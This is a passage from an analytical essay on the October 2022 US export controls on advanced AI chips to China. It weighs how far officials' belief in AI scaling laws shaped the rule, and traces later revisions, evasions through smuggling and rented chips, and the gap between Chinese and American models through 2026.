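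The same evidence gave no better support to confident pessimism, such as Marcus's suggestion that returns might be running out. Officials had only conflicting expert opinions on whether scale would eventually lead to general intelligence.

Nobody in 2022 could have calculated what a rival could do with a given number of chips, or what it couldn't do without them. Officials often have to act on evidence this incomplete. Believing that more compute would produce better AI on average was enough to make chips seem valuable, and the prospect of unwelcome surprises was a reason to act before they happened.

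## How far belief in scaling caused the October 2022 export controls

Some officials who worked on the October 2022 controls had been writing about compute since 2020, and several have since said they expected AI to keep improving with scale, so belief in scaling could have been one cause of the controls. But the US government had been restricting China's access to advanced chips since 2015 for reasons unrelated to language models, and it could have justified much of the rule without any forecast about AI. Belief in scaling best explains the ban on selling the most powerful AI accelerators to anyone in China. It explains the limits on chipmaking and the date of the rule much less well.

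### What the rule restricted

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) required a licence to export to China any chip that reached both of two limits. The first was a score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The second was a rate of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with chips other than its working memory. BIS would normally refuse the licence.

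BIS defined a supercomputer as a system that can reach 100 petaflops (10¹⁷ operations per second) on 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet, which is room for about 400 large cabinets. An exporter who knew that a chip would go into such a machine in China often needed a licence even if the chip was well below the limits for individual chips.

The equipment controls covered 11 kinds of machine that deposit very thin layers of material on a chip. They also covered American goods of any kind for a Chinese factory that made:

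- logic chips, which do calculations, with transistors of 16 or 14 nanometres or smaller, or with a non-flat transistor design
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometres or smaller
- NAND flash, which stores data when the power is off, with 128 layers or more

Americans also needed a licence to supply or service foreign-made machines at these factories.

TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so a rule that covered only goods leaving the United States would have been easy to avoid. BIS therefore used the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims control over goods made abroad if their production depends on certain American technology or software. One version covers the restricted chips if they are going to China from anywhere. Another covers goods for Chinese supercomputers, and a third covers a wider range of goods for 28 Chinese organisations already on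 the Entity List.

BIS expected the rule to add about 1,700 licence applications a year, 1,600 of them because of the limits on chips and the computers that contain them. The equipment controls may have mattered more to China's long-term plans, but the chip limits affected far more everyday trade.

### Why the A100 was over the limit

Nvidia's A100 can perform 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992, which is 4% over the limit. Its links to other chips run at 600 gigabytes per second, which is exactly the other limit. BIS probably started from the A100, which was then the standard chip for training large models, and set round-number limits that would cover it.

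The table compares five chips using their makers' published peak speeds:

| Chip | 16-bit speed × 16 | 64-bit speed × 64 | Transfer rate (gigabytes per second) | Over both limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 (2017) | 2,000 | 499 | 300 | No |
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 4,992 | 1,248 | 600 | Yes |
| AMD MI250 (2021) | 5,794 | 5,792 | 600 or more | Yes |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 15,824 | 4,288 | 900 | Yes |
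| Nvidia RTX 4090 (2022) | 5,285 | 83 | 64 | No |

A fairly small number of A100s could train GPT-3. Running at 40% of their top speed, 1,000 of them would do about 1.25 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second and finish in about 29 days. At 30%, they would take about 39 days. Nvidia researchers estimated in 2021 that 1,024 A100s would need 34 days.

However, the older V100, which OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, stayed on sale to ordinary buyers in China. Running at 40% of top speed, 1,000 V100s could train GPT-3 in about ten weeks. The limit therefore could not have kept a Chinese company from training a similar model, and Huawei had already announced one in 2021.

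The limit would matter more if the best models kept needing more compute. A model that needed 100 times as much compute as GPT-3 would take 20 years to train on 1,000 V100s, and two and a half years on 1,000 H100s. A Chinese company could buy more V100s, but it would need about eight for every H100, along with the electricity and buildings to run them. This is some evidence that the officials who chose the limit expected models to grow, but it isn't strong, because export officials commonly restrict the best version of a technology and leave older ones on sale, whatever they think will happen next.

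### AI training or weapons design

The chip limits also suggest that officials had AI in mind. Engineers who simulate a nuclear explosion or the flow of air over a missile usually work with 64-bit numbers, because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. Neural networks tolerate much less precision, and developers mostly train them with 16-bit numbers. The A100 exceeds the limit because of its 16-bit speed. With 64-bit numbers, it reaches only about a quarter of the limit, and even the H100 stays below it.

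An official who cared only about nuclear weapons would have had little reason to write a chip limit that left the V100 on general sale. Sierra, the supercomputer that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory used to simulate American nuclear weapons, ran on about 17,000 V100s. The supercomputer definition fits a concern about weapons much better. It uses 64-bit and 32-bit speeds, and Sierra's peak of about 125 petaflops exceeded its limit, as did those of China's two best-known machines, Sunway TaihuLight and Tianhe-2A.

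The supercomputer definition also fits AI badly. A thousand A100s could train GPT-3 in a month, but their combined 64-bit speed is 19.5 petaflops, about a fifth of the definition's limit. So BIS seems to have written this test to suit weapons simulation and a separate one to suit AI training.

There are two objections to this reading. First, the chip limit also covers some hardware for scientific computing. AMD's MI250 exceeds the limit on its 64-bit speed alone, and a close relative of that chip runs Frontier, the American supercomputer that was then the fastest in the world. Second, banning sales of the best chips to all Chinese buyers would help keep those chips out of weapons laboratories, which could otherwise buy them through a civilian company. BIS wrote that China's policy of combining civilian and military research made it harder to tell who would finally use a product.

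The transfer limit is weaker evidence of belief in scaling than it looks, because fast links between chips are needed for weapons simulations as well as for training large language models. In a simulation, each processor handles one region of space and exchanges results with its neighbours. The transfer limit also served to spare consumer products. Nvidia released the RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, five days after BIS issued the rule. The card exceeds the rule's speed limit but has no fast links to other chips, so Nvidia could still sell it in China.

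Two people responsible for the policy have since criticised the transfer limit. In ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan*, an interview from after he left office, Sullivan said that the "interconnect speed criteria didn't make sense" and that officials were learning as they went. Buchanan says he would now choose the measure BIS adopted in 2023, a chip's computing power per unit of area. If officials were unsure which measure to use, the one they chose may not reflect a detailed theory of AI.

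### The reasons BIS gave

BIS explained the rule mainly by what China's military and police were already doing. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to "improve the speed and accuracy of its military decision making, planning, and logistics", to guide autonomous systems for tasks such as radar and jamming, and to design and test nuclear weapons, hypersonic missiles (which fly at more than five times the speed of sound) and other advanced missiles. Its remaining reason was that China used AI surveillance tools to track its citizens "without regard for basic human rights".

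In this account, AI is one of several uses of fast computers. BIS noted that China had "announced its intent to become the world leader in AI by 2030", and wrote that the controls would limit China's ability to "further develop AI" for purposes the United States opposed. This is the closest BIS came to an argument about future AI. Its statement of reasons does not mention language models, the compute needed to train them or any expectation that larger models would be more capable. In the chip limits, the closest reference to a neural network is a technical note that lists "artificial neurons" among the computing units an exporter should count.

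BIS gave more detail about nuclear weapons than about AI. It quoted an American intelligence assessment that China intended to at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade. It also explained how faster chips help model nuclear explosions and missile flight.

The list of 28 organisations that BIS singled out reflects the same concerns. It includes seven national supercomputing centres, four universities, several chip designers, and companies such as SenseTime, Megvii and Dahua that sell facial recognition or surveillance cameras. It doesn't include Baidu, Alibaba or the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had trained some of China's largest language models. Officials may still have been concerned about these three, since the chip limits applied to every buyer in China. But someone worried mainly about language models would have chosen different organisations for the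 list.

BIS's published reasons for the rule are not a complete guide to its motives, because an official who believed strongly in scaling would have had good reason to leave it out. BIS had to show that the rule served national security or foreign policy, and it said that it was acting quickly to address "immediate concerns". China's existing weapons programmes were a safer justification than a prediction about software nobody had built. The American government also hoped that Japan and the Netherlands would adopt similar controls, and their officials were more likely to accept an argument about weapons than one about scaling laws.

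### The case that scaling was not needed

American restrictions on chips for Chinese supercomputers began before anyone had published a scaling law for language models. In February 2015 the Commerce Department put four Chinese organisations on the Entity List, including the National University of Defense Technology. The university had used American chips in two supercomputers, Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, that the department believed China was using for nuclear weapons work. The department added five more organisations in June 2019 because of their work on faster machines.

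The legal method for the October 2022 controls came from the earlier US campaign against Huawei. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, recounts how the first Trump administration put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019. The listing did little at first, because suppliers argued that goods not shipped from the United States were not American exports. In 2020 the administration used the foreign direct product rule to stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei. It also put SMIC on the Entity List and pressed the Netherlands not to let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China.

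The foreign direct product rule closed the gap that the first Huawei listing had left. Officials could then have arrived at most of the October 2022 rule by looking for the remaining gaps. Chris McGuire describes the chip ban in a similar way in *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations interview. He says that the Trump administration had cut one company off from chips, and that he and his colleagues cut a whole country off from certain types of chip.

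Weapons research gave officials a reason to adopt a countrywide ban. In April 2021 The Washington Post reported that a Chinese military research centre was simulating hypersonic missiles on a supercomputer with chips from Phytium, a Chinese company that designed them with American software and had TSMC make them. BIS put Phytium and six other organisations on the Entity List that week. But a list works only if officials know the buyer, and new companies can appear faster than an agency can investigate them. A countrywide ban avoids this problem.

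Fear about chip supply explains another part of the rule. During the 2021 shortage, car factories closed for lack of cheap chips, and American officials worried about depending on Taiwan. They also feared that subsidised Chinese factories would take over parts of the market. The limit on NAND flash fits this concern much better than it fits a concern about AI. Storage chips have little effect on the speed of AI training, and the limit was set at 128 layers, a level that YMTC, China's main maker of these chips, had recently reached.

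This explanation accounts for a large part of the rule, including the foreign direct product rule, the supercomputer definition and the controls on memory factories. It accounts less well for the limits on individual chips. Phytium's chips were CPUs, and exporters could still send powerful American CPUs to ordinary buyers in China after October 2022 because none came close to the limit of 4,800. If the only aim had been to stop another company like Phytium, AI accelerators would have been an odd product to ban nationwide.

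So officials must have cared about AI in particular, but they could have cared about AI chips without believing in scaling. Facial recognition, drones and radar signal analysis all use neural networks and benefit from accelerators. An official who expected language models to stop improving in 2023 might still have wanted to keep A100s away from China's armed forces.

### The CHIPS and Science Act as a comparison

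President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act two months before BIS issued the controls, and some of the same White House staff worked on both. Congress provided $52.7 billion for the semiconductor industry, including $39 billion to subsidise factories. Senators John Cornyn and Mark Warner had introduced an early version in June 2020. Supporters pointed out that the US share of global chip manufacturing had fallen from 37% in 1990 to about 12%.

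Almost none of the CHIPS Act depended on AI. Congress reserved $2 billion for older kinds of chip, which cars and weapons need but which are no use for training large models. Companies that took the subsidies also had to agree not to expand advanced production in China for ten years. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan calls the Act a supply-chain policy and says a person could support it without believing in "even really powerful AI systems".

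The CHIPS and Science Act shows that by 2022 both parties in Congress were willing to spend heavily on chips, and to limit business with China, because of worries about manufacturing and Taiwan. Where the export controls reflect the same worries, belief in scaling isn't needed to explain them. But the controls also include a limit, absent from the Act, that chips reach mainly through the kind of arithmetic used to train neural networks. The supply-chain argument doesn't explain that limit, since refusing to sell A100s to China does nothing to bring chip factories back to the United States.

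### What officials said later

Buchanan has given the strongest testimony that scaling mattered. In the interview ChinaTalk published in January 2026, he said that the "strongest technical signal" probably came from the 2020 scaling paper by Kaplan, Amodei and their colleagues. GPT-3 then gave further evidence that large investments in compute would pay off. He said this was enough to convince him and others heading into the Biden administration that computing power was important. He named Chhabra, Khan, McGuire and Teddy Collins as part of the small group that shared this belief.

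But in the same interview Buchanan said that the chip controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) He recalled that he and his colleagues had justified the controls by talking about nuclear weapons and modelling for cryptology, the study of codes, before even considering very powerful AI. His statements are compatible, since belief in scaling may have persuaded him to work on the policy while other reasons persuaded the rest of the government to adopt it.

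McGuire's account is similar but more cautious. He said the administration had "a theory" that the scaling laws would hold, and that AI would therefore become much more powerful and compute much more important. He expected AI to help with military logistics, battlefield decisions and cyber operations. He said some colleagues were completely convinced, while he might have put himself among those who saw it as a strong possibility. He said they all thought the policy had a very positive return "no matter what".

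That last claim is probably too simple. The controls threatened the sales of some of America's most valuable companies, strained relations with allies and risked retaliation from China. According to The Wire China, China provided 21% of Nvidia's revenue in 2022. If AI had been about to stop improving, the controls would have had less benefit and done about as much harm. McGuire and his colleagues may still have supported them, but a cautious president or commerce secretary might not have. Belief in scaling could have affected the decision by making the likely benefit look large enough to justify the harm.

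Sullivan had more influence over the decision than either of them, and he seems to have been less committed to a theory. He said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China* that demonstrations of language models, starting early in his time in office, "definitely made an impression" on him. He believed policy had to take the possibility of very powerful AI seriously, but said he had trouble with abstract ideas such as AI improving itself. He did not say whether he saw the demonstrations before he supported the chip controls.

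The officials who spoke to The Wire China described mixed motives. They believed America's lead in AI was at stake and considered it critical to national security. But they recalled that their first instructions, given during the transition before Biden took office, concerned chipmaking machines. They added AI chips later, in what The Wire China calls "a critical extension of the plan".

This sequence matches the change from what CSET researchers Khan and Flynn had proposed in 2020, which was to keep selling China chips for commercial use. The ban ended those sales for the most powerful accelerators. Officials would have had good reason to end them if they believed that commercial AI models would soon become important to national power, because chips sold to a company like Alibaba would then help China even if its military never used them. Scaling research makes that belief more plausible.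 But officials might also have concluded, after the reports about Phytium, that they could not keep commercial and military buyers apart.

### How much is hindsight

All these recollections date from after ChatGPT's release, when belief in scaling had become something to be proud of. Buchanan, for example, described hypotheses that he couldn't prove to anyone in 2021 and that had since come true. He also disclosed that he advises Anthropic, whose founders include several people who wrote the scaling paper. This gives him reasons to remember the paper as important, though it doesn't make his account false.

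In his 2020 Foreign Affairs article, he argued that Washington undervalued compute, which supports part of the account. He did not cite the scaling paper, but a magazine article for general readers has little room for technical papers, so the omission proves little. However, in his published work at the time he argued that leading AI needed a lot of compute, which is a weaker claim than that more compute would reliably improve it.

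Sullivan's language has changed more clearly. In his September 2022 speech, he treated AI as one of several computing technologies. In 2025, he told The Wire China that "Frontier AI will confer strategic, military, and intelligence advantages" that America should never surrender. He may already have believed this in 2022, but he didn't say it in the speech.

Other people have reinterpreted the controls too. Axios' *How the U.S. is trying to stay ahead of China* (June 2023) described the effort to keep advanced chips out of China as a way to keep Chinese AI firms "behind the curve". Sebastian Mallaby had supported the controls in a long essay for The Washington Post, yet he began his Council on Foreign Relations interview with McGuire by asking how officials had set their priorities after ChatGPT appeared. He then realised he had misremembered the order of events.

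The witnesses are also not fully independent of one another. Buchanan and McGuire worked together, and The Wire China's unnamed sources may include them or people they have discussed these events with. A shared account from one group of colleagues is weaker evidence than separate accounts from officials at Commerce, Defense and Energy who had no attachment to the theory.

Some evidence from before ChatGPT supports a link between belief in scaling and the controls. A week before the rule, Chhabra named large language models among the administration's worries about the chips that Nvidia could no longer freely sell to China. Outside experts also quickly recognised the controls as AI policy. In October 2022, CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* called them "a genuine landmark in U.S.-China relations". Gregory Allen, a researcher there, later told The Wire China that CSET and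 the NSCAI had been the most influential outside institutions in developing such policies. Another analyst called the controls "an act of war". Ten days after the rule, Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, said that technology was at the heart of the competition under way.

These reactions show that people did not need ChatGPT to connect the controls with AI. They are weaker evidence of a belief in scaling, since an analyst could call something an AI policy while thinking of facial recognition or drones. Chhabra's remark is more specific, but it is one item in a list that also included weapons development.

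### Which parts of the policy scaling explains

Belief in scaling helps most to explain which chips BIS restricted. Concern about weapons led to the supercomputer definition, and concern about manufacturing led to the factory limits, but neither explains why BIS banned the A100 and left the V100 on sale. A belief that compute matters for AI explains that choice, but a belief that AI will keep improving with compute explains it somewhat better, because a limit this high would do little to stop China from copying the models of 2020. McGuire recalls that he and his colleagues expected the controls to hurt more as the best models needed more chips. His account fits the numbers in the rule, though he gave it four years later.

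Belief in scaling also helps explain why the chip ban applied to commercial buyers, if officials thought a private company's language model could matter to national security. BIS gave a different and equally good explanation, that civilian buyers are hard to tell from military ones. The restrictions on factories were also broad, but for other reasons. They covered storage and working memory as well as logic chips, and the plan for them began with machines that CSET had wanted to restrict on general military and industrial grounds.

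Other considerations kept the rule from being broader. According to The Wire China, Biden told his staff to use a scalpel, although he told them to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China more generally. Sullivan told ChinaTalk that officials had considered how China might retaliate, including by restricting rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. They also had to persuade allies, companies and other parts of the government. Buchanan wanted stronger controls, but said that someone in Sullivan's position had to balance concerns that Buchanan himself did not. If belief in scaling had been the main influence on everyone involved, the controls would probably have been stricter.

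The policy's aim is harder to attribute to belief in scaling. Sullivan wanted the largest possible lead in certain foundational technologies. Someone who expects AI to improve quickly has good reason to want this, because a two-year lead would then be worth much more. But someone who sees computing as the basis of modern weapons could want the same thing. China's growing strength had also made officials in both parties less willing to settle for a fixed lead.

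Belief in scaling explains the timing of the controls least well. Around Christmas 2021, Sullivan asked at a party why the United States should not use the foreign direct product rule on Russia if it was already planning to use it on China. The plan therefore existed before DeepMind published the Chinchilla results in March 2022 and Google announced PaLM in April. Biden had approved the controls by early 2022. The 2022 research may have strengthened officials' confidence, but it came too late to have given them the idea.

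Several practical matters determined the timing of the controls. Nvidia was about to begin full production of the H100, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. Talks with Japan and the Netherlands were going slowly. In August 2022, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and China responded by firing missiles into the surrounding waters. A former official told The Wire China that this reaction created an "enabling environment" for the controls, although they were not a response to it. Alan Estevez, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, said that October that the rule was ready and "we decided to execute it". Of these factors, only the H100 was linked to scaling, since Nvidia had designed it partly to train Transformers faster. But officials would have had the same deadline whatever their reason for keeping the best chips from China.

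Without belief in scaling, the United States would probably still have tightened its controls on Chinese chipmaking and supercomputers in 2022 or soon afterwards. It is less likely that it would have banned the sale of AI accelerators to all of China that year. This judgement is counterfactual, and there is little public evidence for it.

### Records that would settle it

The paper that Sullivan's staff prepared for Biden before he approved the controls would be the best evidence of how much belief in scaling mattered. If it included a forecast of what AI could do with more compute, scaling was part of the case that persuaded the president. If it covered only weapons, surveillance and chipmaking, scaling was at most a private motive of the people who wrote it.

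Early drafts of the chip limits would show when officials added AI accelerators to a plan that had begun with machines, and who proposed the figures of 4,800 and 600. The Energy Department, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, helped draft the policy. The weapons explanation would be much stronger if the department's experts suggested the transfer limit, while the scaling explanation would be stronger if the limit came from Buchanan's group with a note about the size of the clusters that train language models. Sullivan's calendar and briefing papers could show which AI companies gave him demonstrations, and whether they did so before early 2022.

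Most of these are presidential records, which the public can begin requesting in January 2030, five years after Biden left office. The government can keep some closed for longer, and many are probably classified. People can already request Commerce Department files, but agencies may withhold internal discussions for up to 25 years.

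## Whether control of chips preserved a lead

People who believed in scaling expected that the October 2022 controls could keep China short of compute, and that the shortage would hurt China more each year as the best models grew. The controls only partly limited China's compute, because Chinese companies bought chips early, found legal substitutes, smuggled some chips and rented others abroad. American developers still used far more compute than Chinese ones. But at the end of 2025 Chinese models were still only months behind, and the gap had not steadily widened.

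### Chinese models and computing plans in 2021 and 2022

Chinese laboratories were pursuing scale before the controls. In April 2021, Huawei and its research partners responded to GPT-3 by training three models, of 2.6 billion, 13 billion and about 200 billion parameters, to see how much size helped. *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) cites findings that language models could be "steadily improved simply by enlarging" the model and its training data. The team used 2,048 of Huawei's own Ascend 910 chips, which TSMC had made before the United States stopped it from supplying Huawei.

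The largest model had the lowest loss at the end of training, but its loss of 2.49 was only about 6% below the smallest model's 2.64. Under Kaplan's formula, an 80-fold increase in parameters with ample data would cut the loss by about 28%. Zeng and colleagues saw that the loss was still falling when they stopped, and called their models under-trained. They had moved half the chips to other experiments partway through training. They reported scores on standard tasks only for the two smaller models. Huawei clearly believed in scale and could build a very large model, but it had not yet got the full benefit of the model's size.

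The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed laboratory, announced Wu Dao 2.0 that June, with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. The academy's chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, stated the scaling hypothesis when he told the launch conference that big models and big computers were the way to artificial general intelligence. The parameter count overstates the achievement, though, because Wu Dao used a "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the network processes each token. It therefore needed much less compute than an ordinary model of that size.

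Tsinghua University's GLM-130B was smaller and better documented. The developers trained it in mid-2022 on 400 billion tokens, using 768 A100s. Its training compute was 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual formula, almost exactly GPT-3's total. The paper *GLM-130B* (2022) credits a state science fund and the company Zhipu.AI with supporting the work. In *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, Ding and Xiao (2023) found similar collaboration among government, industry and universities across the 26 Chinese models they surveyed.

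In February 2022 the Chinese government launched "East Data, West Computing", a plan that approved eight computing hubs and ten clusters of data centres, and aimed to move work from the crowded east to western provinces with cheap land and electricity. The plan shows that Beijing regarded computing as national infrastructure. But much of the work the government planned to move was storage and routine data processing, which can tolerate the delay of a long connection, so the plan is weak evidence about whether officials expected larger models to be more capable, although people sometimes cite it.

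American officials were at least right that, by October 2022, Chinese developers wanted a great deal of compute and got nearly all of their best chips from Nvidia or TSMC.

### The A800 and the change of measure in 2023

About a month after the rule, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links to other chips slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. Its processing score had not changed, but it no longer reached both of the rule's limits. In 2023 Nvidia modified the H100 in the same way and sold it as the H800.

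The slower links hindered Chinese developers less than the officials who set the limit had probably hoped. They mainly affected traffic among the eight or so chips inside one server. Between servers, data already moved at only about 50 gigabytes per second per chip, and engineers had years of practice in arranging work so that chips exchanged less data.

BIS changed the rule on 17 October 2023. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, it dropped the interconnect speed criterion and adopted performance density, which is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip now needed a licence if it scored 4,800 or more, whatever its interconnect speed, so the rule covered the A800 and H800. A chip also needed one if it scored at least 1,600 and had a density of at least 5.92. Without the density test, a manufacturer could have divided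 one large chip into several small ones, each under the limit, and sold them together. The A100's density is about 6.04, so BIS seems to have based the threshold on that chip again.

Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368 with a density of about 2.9. It was poor for training but had faster memory than the H100, and neither test counted memory. Memory speed matters a lot when a model is answering questions, because the chip must read the parameters again for each new token. By early 2025, when developers were letting models reason at length before answering, generating answers had become a large share of the work. The US government began requiring a licence for the H20 that April, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge (RTTNews, *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders*, 2026). Both times, officials based the limits on how developers were using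 chips at the time, and then either Nvidia or the developers changed what they were doing.

### Early purchases, smuggling and rented chips

Chinese companies also had chips from before the controls. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that later founded DeepSeek, had bought about 10,000 A100s by then. Other companies used smugglers. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, so the scale of the smuggling is very uncertain.

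Renting chips was easier, and for years it appeared to be legal. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and other cloud companies. He also said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data centres in a few years, much of it for Chinese companies, and that Meta had roughly that much worldwide at the start of 2024. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that a company selling computing time was not exporting anything. A government can stop a chip at a border, as the 2020 case for controls assumed, but someone in another country could still use the chip remotely.

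### The case that the controls failed

The most famous example supporting this case is DeepSeek. In December 2024 it released V3, trained on 2,048 H800s in just under two months, and in January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. DeepSeek estimated that training V3 cost $5.6 million at rental prices, excluding salaries and earlier experiments. On 27 January, Nvidia's market value fell by nearly $600 billion.

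Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of many American and Chinese models and scored them on its Capabilities Index:

| Model | Country | Release | Estimated training compute | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | United States | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 126 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | China | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 139 |
| Grok 4 | United States | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 147 |
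| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 150 |
| Qwen3-Max | China | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 145 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 145 |

(Epoch AI calls its compute estimates for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max speculative.)

Two comparisons between models count against the view that compute would decide who led. R1 scored well above GPT-4 with about a fifth of the compute. Grok 4 used over 30 times as much compute as Qwen3-Max and scored only about two points higher.

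In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3...* reports that early assessments put it level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 but behind the best American models. A week before the announcement, the research firm SemiAnalysis had called Chinese laboratories too "compute poor" to reach the frontier. Anika Somaia of DeepMind argued that the whole Western policy was based on the assumption that computing power determines capability, and that Moonshot had learned to use computing power more efficiently because it was scarce.

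Critics add that the controls gave China a reason to make its own chips. TrendForce, a market research company, expects Chinese suppliers led by Huawei and Cambricon to take nearly 80% of China's AI server market in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). Foreign suppliers' share is falling from 34% to 21%. CSIS had warned of this result, and Khan and Flynn had hoped to avoid it by keeping finished chips on sale. But if a government keeps foreign chips out of a market, domestic suppliers will have most of that market even if they make far fewer chips than customers want.

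### The case that the effect was only delayed

DeepSeek is better evidence about the gaps in the 2022 rule than about what China can do without American chips, since Nvidia could legally sell it H800s until October 2023. DeepSeek's methods also gave it little lasting advantage over richer rivals, because it published them and a company with 20 times as many chips can use them at that larger scale.

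The table also contains some support for the controls. Between January and November 2025, the compute used for these strong Chinese models hardly changed, with Kimi K2 Thinking using about as much as R1. The compute used for leading models worldwide had been growing about fivefold a year. Moonshot and DeepSeek might have chosen not to use more, but a shortage of chips would produce the same pattern.

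Chinese developers say they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the chip embargo. In its December 2025 technical paper on V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to its having less training compute than leading closed models. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said a month later that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. Companies that want more chips have a reason to complain, but DeepSeek's admission of a weakness in its own product, made in a technical paper, is harder to dismiss as lobbying. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips.

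A chip shortage could also hurt AI companies in ways that tests of their best models don't measure. Dean Ball, an OpenAI strategist and former government adviser, said in The Decoder that Chinese companies give models away partly because they lack the computing capacity to run them for users. He is hardly neutral, since OpenAI competes with those models. Still, a company that cannot run its model for many paying customers loses revenue it could have spent on the next one.

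Kimi K3 fits poorly with the claim that scale no longer matters. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and in *On Kimi K3* the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attributes many of its gains to its size. He also notes that its preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch AI's index lies exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models.

This defence doesn't say when the controls should take effect. If their effect can always be put off until the next loophole is closed, no result can count against them. If leading compute grows fivefold a year and better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months, the combined effect is equivalent to about a 14-fold increase in compute each year. By this rough estimate, a developer with the same methods and a sixteenth of the compute, which is roughly Kimi K2 Thinking's position against GPT-5, would be about a year behind. The actual gap was shorter,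 since an American model, OpenAI's o3, had passed Kimi K2 Thinking's score about seven months earlier. Chinese developers therefore did somewhat better than their compute would suggest, but not by enough to make compute look irrelevant.

### The gap in 2026

When Kimi K3 appeared, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American cushion might have collapsed. In April, it noted, the US government's testing centre had put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had measured a related gap in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. These figures compare different things:

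| Source | Comparison | Tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data to December 2025 | Chinese with American models | Capabilities Index | 7 months on average since 2023, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight with closed models | Capabilities Index | 4 months on average since January 2026 |
| AISI, 2026 | Open-weight with closed models | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
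| US testing centre, reported by Axios, April 2026 | DeepSeek's newest with leading American models | The centre's own assessment | About 8 months |

A gap in months is the time since the leading models first reached the follower's score. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, a level Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. But the plausible range for Kimi K2.6's score was 148 to 159, which includes the scores of almost every leading American model from GPT-5 to the best one that month.

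The open-weight and Chinese categories only partly overlap, since Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed and OpenAI has released open ones. When the best open model is Chinese, though, the national gap can be no larger than the gap for open models, and China's closed models could make it smaller. None of these comparisons includes unreleased models.

Kimi K3 narrowed the gap less than the headline implied. Mowshowitz thought it was at least four months behind and probably six. In July, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) included a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The leading American models averaged 76% and Kimi K3 scored 32%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Cyber skill was among the abilities that most worried American officials, so this comparison may be more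 useful to them than an average over many subjects.

On Epoch AI's index, China has never been more than 14 months behind since 2023, and Huawei had earlier taken only 11 months to respond to GPT-3 with a model of its own. This is a less dramatic change than the one described by the German broadcaster DW (2026), which wrote that China had gone from being up to five years behind to a few months. The best score on the index has risen about twice as fast since 2024 as before, so a lead of the same length now means a larger gap in scores. A seven-month lead now equals nearly nine points, up from under five at the old rate.

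### The H20, the H200 and the rule on renting

Most of the 2022 restrictions were still in force at the end of 2026, but the United States had stopped trying to withhold every powerful chip from China. It cleared the H20 for sale in mid-2025, a few months after restricting it. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, whose processing score is more than three times the 2022 limit. A January 2026 BIS rule replaced the presumption of refusal with a review of each application. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026) lists the conditions, including independent testing in the United States, a 25% tariff and a cap on sales to China at half the number sold to American customers.

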